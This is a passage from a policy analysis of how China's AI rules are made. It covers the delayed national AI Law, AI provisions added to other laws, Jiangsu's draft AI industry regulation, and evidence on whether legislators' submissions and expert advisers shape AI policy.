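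The State Council's plan, released on 11 May together with the Standing Committee's, uses stronger language. In the preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and to improve the rules on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. But none of the 42 draft laws in the plan is an AI law, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It lists 14 for submission that year and 28 more in preparation, including one on cybercrime.

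The change from "a draft AI Law" in 2023 to "comprehensive legislation" in 2026 may also matter. The newer phrase could still mean a single statute, but it doesn't commit the government to one. Wu Zeng, a deputy justice minister, used the newer phrase in May 2026 when promising faster research, according to Huanqiu.

Part of the delay comes from disagreement over what the law is for. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was difficult for every country and that China had to balance regulation and "safeguarding". Drafting is also slow in neighbouring fields. In 2024, one of the NPC's special committees formed a team with 18 other agencies to write a Digital Economy Promotion Law. That law was further along than the AI Law in the five-year plan, but the 2026 annual plan doesn't list it by name either.

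The Standing Committee could still move quickly if the Party's leaders wanted it to, because both 2026 plans allow for laws that carry out the Central Committee's decisions. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). The next day the Standing Committee's leaders met to decide which drafts to put before its members. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions AI only once, saying that the Standing Committee was to consider ratifying an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

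### Rules that arrived through other laws

While the AI Law was pending, the Standing Committee wrote provisions on AI into laws it was already revising. In October 2025 it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The draft at its second reading supported basic research, work on algorithms and building AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The draft also called for better ethical standards, closer monitoring of security risks and stronger safety regulation.

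The amendment put AI safety in a national statute, which the AI Law bills had not done. But the article mostly describes what the state will support and improve. Although the amendment also raised fines for cybersecurity violations, a regulator would need more detailed rules before it could penalise a developer for, say, releasing a model that had failed a safety test.

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which reached the Standing Committee in August 2026, is much more specific. Before a self-driving car could use public roads, it would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it. Manufacturers and importers would be responsible for the car's traffic violations, road safety, cybersecurity and data security, according to People's Daily. They would not be allowed to exaggerate what its self-driving functions can do. The required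 test is close to the compulsory test before release that the computer scientist in the earlier example wanted, but it applies only to cars.

Some provinces are also moving faster than the national legislature. In Jiangsu, two groups of ten provincial deputies filed bills in 2026 for what they titled a regulation to promote the AI industry's development. Yangtse Evening Post (2026) reported that a committee of the provincial congress merged the bills and agreed that local legislation was necessary, and that by May the regulation was one of the province's key legislative projects for the year.

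## Do the submissions change AI policy?

The best evidence that deputies can influence law predates the current interest in AI. Xing Binwen, now a law professor at Jilin University, reviewed every special committee report on deputies' bills from 1983 to 2015, covering 10,072 bills. The NPC and its Standing Committee have not acted directly on any deputies' bill for a law in four decades, so Xing looked for indirect effects. Xing reported four in 2017, which NPC Observer summarises.

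One way deputies influence legislation is by getting a law into an official plan. The 1993 consumer protection law entered the plans, and later passed, because deputies had asked for it years earlier. NPC Observer gives an example from after the period Xing studied. In 2021, a bill to protect China's fertile black soil prompted the NPC's agriculture committee to draft a law and submit it that year. Since 2015, the Standing Committee has been legally required to consider deputies' bills and suggestions when it draws up its plans, so it finishes each annual plan after the March session.

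Bills can also speed up a law that is already planned. Xing argues that repeated requests help build agreement on difficult laws. These requests also make the drafters disclose their progress every year, because the special committees have to report on each bill.

Bills change the text of a law much more rarely. In 2007 the Standing Committee adopted an amendment to the Civil Procedure Law based mainly on a bill deputies filed that year. Its lead sponsor, Jiang Bixin, was president of Hunan's high court and became a vice president of the Supreme People's Court that December. So the clearest case of deputies writing law involved a senior judge proposing rules for courts. NPC Observer knows of no other case like it, partly because so few bills contain well-drafted text.

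Finally, bills can push agencies to enforce existing law better or to admit that it has gaps. For years, deputies asked for a law to replace the 1950s household registration rules. In 2002 an NPC committee agreed that the rules were out of date, but the law did not become a formal project in a five-year plan until 2023.

None of these examples concerns AI. Xing studied only bills, while the best-known AI scientists and executives have mostly filed suggestions and CPPCC proposals. Xing also used reports written by the special committees, which have some reason to be generous to deputies. A few clear successes among 10,072 bills show that deputies can influence policy, but not that they often do.

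The AI Law bills fit Xing's second channel best, because outsiders learned about the drafting from the committee's answers. The 2023 bill might also have helped get the law into a plan, since deputies filed it three months before the State Council listed a draft AI Law. But ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier, and the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that April, so officials had plenty of other reasons to start thinking about a law.

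### Where analysts look for the origins of AI rules

Concordia AI, whose newsletters follow Chinese AI safety policy closely, gives the submissions little space. Its account of the 2024 session covered them in one of five points, and the others dealt mainly with official reports and senior officials' activities. It based its 2025 analysis on three official work reports and did not mention submissions. In 2026 it put a short section on them at the end of a long analysis of the new Five-Year Plan, the government's work reports and ministers' press conferences.

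Concordia AI never argues that the submissions have no effect. It would probably cover them only briefly anyway, because it focuses mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, which few deputies or members have raised. Still, its choices of what to cover suggest where it expects to find policy. For example, it told readers to wait for the legislature's detailed plans before judging the prospects for an AI Law in 2026.

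Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced the origins of China's AI rules in more detail. He starts with the text of a finished regulation and works backwards to find who first proposed each term and requirement. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or social problem creates a need for policy, and economic and political conditions limit the options.
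- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology.** These determine what counts as a problem and which answers are acceptable. Xi sets a general direction but does not seem to have managed the AI rules in detail.
- **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over possible solutions.
- **The Party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries and Party bodies compete for control of an issue and write the rules. The CAC led the first wave.

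Ideas can move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two.

His first case began in September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies pushed couriers to run red lights and ride against traffic. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve these algorithms, and a group of agencies told them to stop using the strictest delivery times. That August, the CAC included protections for such workers in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) reports that advisers who worked on the draft named the article as the reason for those provisions.

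In the other case, the regulator used a term that a company had proposed. Officials were preparing to regulate "deepfakes" when Tencent's research institute called the word unscientific in a May 2020 report and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media, but the CAC used it in the title of its draft regulation in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the draft. He thinks the report may have partly backfired, because the CAC's definition also covered the many harmless uses Tencent had described, including AI-generated text.

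Neither of Sheehan's papers mentions deputies' or members' submissions. He discusses the NPC mainly as the body that would have to approve a future AI Law, and writes that it was not involved in the recent AI regulations. Because Sheehan spoke to people who had advised the drafters, this is fairly strong evidence against a large role for submissions in the two regulations he examined closely. It is weaker evidence about submissions in general, because he examined only those two, both from before the surge of AI submissions in 2023, and any outsider would find it hard to trace a suggestion that an agency answered privately.

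Deputies and members could also influence AI policy by taking part in public debate. Zhou Hongyi's warnings about AI-enabled hacking reach officials through newspapers as well as the CPPCC, and his CPPCC proposal gives reporters a reason to print them.

In ChinaTalk, Yu is more hopeful and describes the Two Sessions as a chance for people outside the Party-state to take part in lawmaking. Yu expected the government to support industrial uses of AI, computing hardware, data, education and security if officials took the 2024 proposals seriously. Much of this became policy. According to Concordia AI, the 2026 Five-Year Plan covers chips, computing infrastructure, data and the use of AI across industries. But Premier Li had announced the AI+ Initiative at the 2024 session, and Yu describes most of the proposals as interpretations of it. Yu also warned that what the delegates propose and what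 the government does are "two different things".

Unlike most of their colleagues, Zhu Songchun and Liu Qingfeng asked for a national effort on AGI. The 2026 plan includes a line about "exploring pathways" towards AGI, which Concordia AI calls the plan's most novel addition on AI. The two men may have helped to keep the idea under discussion. But the line is far from the crash programme that Zhu wanted, and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, had already mentioned AGI in 2023.

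### Three requests, and what came before them

Comparing dates is a useful way to rule out influence, since a request cannot have started a policy that already existed. But a policy that follows a request may have had another cause, so dates cannot prove influence.

When Lei Jun filed his suggestion on face swapping and voice cloning in March 2025, officials had been working on the problem for six years. In April 2019, two months after a face-swapped television clip went viral, a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code against faking a person's likeness. According to Sheehan, the subcommittee acted after "some ministries" raised the issue. The deep synthesis regulation, in force since January 2023, required watermarks on all AI-generated content and a conspicuous label where the content might mislead people. The CAC drafted more detailed labelling rules in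 2024.

Lei therefore did not start the regulation of deepfakes, but he did ask for a dedicated law, which the existing rules didn't provide. Labelling rules would not fully meet that request. The same year, Li Dongsheng asked for platforms to make users label deepfakes, which was closer to what the CAC was already drafting.

Ma Yide's proposal to assess AI's effect on jobs also followed official policy. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment, and in January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it would issue documents on AI and jobs. Ma made his proposal two months later. China Policy describes this background, which suggests that even the phrase "employment impact assessment" came from the Party.

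According to this account, the Central Committee had not adopted Ma's specific proposals to make companies pay for retraining when a project destroyed more jobs than it created, or to define "technology-driven unemployment" as grounds for longer benefits. If either appeared in the labour ministry's documents, that would be much better evidence of Ma's influence than a general promise to assess the effects of AI.

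Miao Wei's case shows how misleading the order of events can be. In March 2026 he called for a joint emergency system with regular drills. Around the end of July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) promised something similar, saying it would set up systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to a round-up of ministries' AI plans by CCTV News (2026). The NDRC also promised faster work on an AI Law. On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council listed the same three functions in a document on economic development, according to National Business Daily (2026).

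But the formula is older than Miao's article. Xi spoke about AI at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, according to a reading list from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025). Concordia AI found that the Five-Year Plan's wording on monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely matched his remarks. Two months before that session, the government had added AI safety to the risks covered by its National Emergency Response Plan. The later promises repeat Xi's language and, as reported, leave out Miao's drills. The most likely explanation is that Miao and the agencies were all following Xi.

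Officials normally brief deputies and members before the session and suggest topics to them, so many requests would match current policy even if nobody in government read them.

A request that follows existing policy can still be useful. Central documents often state an aim in a single phrase and leave ministries to decide who must do what and who pays. Ma offered the labour ministry answers to these questions. Sheehan describes the ministries as highly competitive, so support from deputies might also help one ministry persuade another. Xing found that repeating a request mattered most for laws that were already in the plans.

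### Jiangsu's AI regulation

The link between deputies and an AI rule is easier to see in Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai. Provincial deputies submitted two bills calling for an AI regulation, and the committee that handled them told the provincial legislature that it had discussed their content with the province's industry department during the drafting. The subjects included computing power, industrial applications, innovation and training, according to the Yangtse Evening Post.

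The provincial legislature's standing committee first reviewed the draft on 29 July. It contained a section on tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and that companies use to price their services. Under the draft, local governments are to encourage the production and supply of tokens and explore ways to trade them. Xinhua Daily (2026), a Jiangsu newspaper, attributes these provisions to suggestions from members of the provincial CPPCC and others. It is unusual for a news report to name a group of political advisers so directly as a source of particular content in an AI rule.

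It is less clear that the regulation exists because of deputies. Both bills used the title that the draft now has, and in one of them deputies asked the province to pass it "as soon as possible", so the project may already have been known. According to Xinhua Daily, the draft's definition of the AI industry drew on the experience of Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places, so the province may also have followed their example in deciding to regulate. It is unclear from the coverage whether the plan or the bills came first.

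The regulation has not passed either. It was still a draft when it returned to the standing committee on 30 November, according to Xinhua Daily. Yangtse Evening Post reports that the full provincial congress is due to vote on it in early 2027. A separate regulation for the city of Suzhou came into force on 1 December 2026. Xinhua Daily calls it the first AI regulation in Jiangsu and does not credit it to any deputies.

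Nanjing, the provincial capital, is drafting its own regulation. Tang Weihua, a city deputy and vice president of a local engineering company, wanted the regulation to create an AI ethics committee that would review major public projects before they began. This is one of the few requests at any level for a check before AI is used. Nanjing Daily (2026) reports that the drafters accepted most of the suggestions they received, but it does not specify whether Tang's was among them.

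All three regulations mainly promote the industry. Jiangsu's draft also provides for ethics work and a safety system shared by several departments, but the coverage credits political advisers only with the content on producing and selling tokens. Unlike in the national legislature, ten signatures were enough for each bill in Jiangsu, and the province could act without settling the arguments between ministries that have slowed the national law.

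### Other ways for a scientist to shape the rules

The computer scientist who wants every large AI model tested for safety before release may do better by helping to write a technical standard than by filing a suggestion.

The CAC has limited AI expertise, so it consults outsiders. Sheehan reports that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some give general advice, and others draft parts of the text, sometimes in a formal "expert drafting small group". Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, proposed a public register of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Such a register is now a central part of Chinese AI regulation. During the CAC's later consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used.

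Standards committees offer even more direct influence over testing. After the generative AI rules of 2023, officials began to register models only once they were satisfied that the models were safe enough. In October 2023, the standards committee TC260 published the first draft of its 2024 standard, with tests a model would have to pass before registering. An expert who helped choose those tests could affect which models reached the public, which is what the scientist wants. Concordia AI reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has since set up its own standards committee, with a working group on safety.

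Industry bodies can also do preparatory work for AI rules. In 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and state bodies, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's committee held workshops with academics and companies, and by 2020 it had turned its draft requirements for news recommendation into a certification scheme. In December 2024, 17 companies, among them Liu Qingfeng's iFlytek, endorsed safety commitments that the alliance had drawn up, including testing and dedicated safety teams.

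Scientists can also advise governments directly. In March 2024 Beijing's city government created an expert committee on AI strategy, with at least seven members from universities, research institutes and companies. According to Concordia AI, the AI ethics researcher Zeng Yi was the only member who had publicly expressed major concern about risks from the most advanced AI. The committee discussed safety, AGI and chips at its first meeting. The scholars who drafted their own AI laws did not need seats at the Two Sessions either. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) contains the first version of the Model Law, which a research group under a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project published in August 2023.

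These routes depend on an invitation, or at least on officials' interest. The head of a CAC bureau may rely on experts they already know, and the CAC does not always publish the names of its advisers. The known successes may also make these routes look more effective than they are, because scholars like to mention rules they influenced and have less reason to mention advice that officials ignored.

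Scientists who sit in the NPC or CPPCC have a right to a reply that outside experts lack. In 2025 State Council departments handled 8,754 NPC suggestions and 4,868 CPPCC proposals, all on schedule, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). An agency that would rather not discuss safety tests must still reply, and if it publishes the reply, other researchers can hold the agency to it.

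The seat also brings publicity each March. This probably matters more to a professor with no company or public following than to Zhou Hongyi or Lei Jun, whom reporters would interview anyway. The session may be the only time each year when a national newspaper will print the professor's views on testing AI models.
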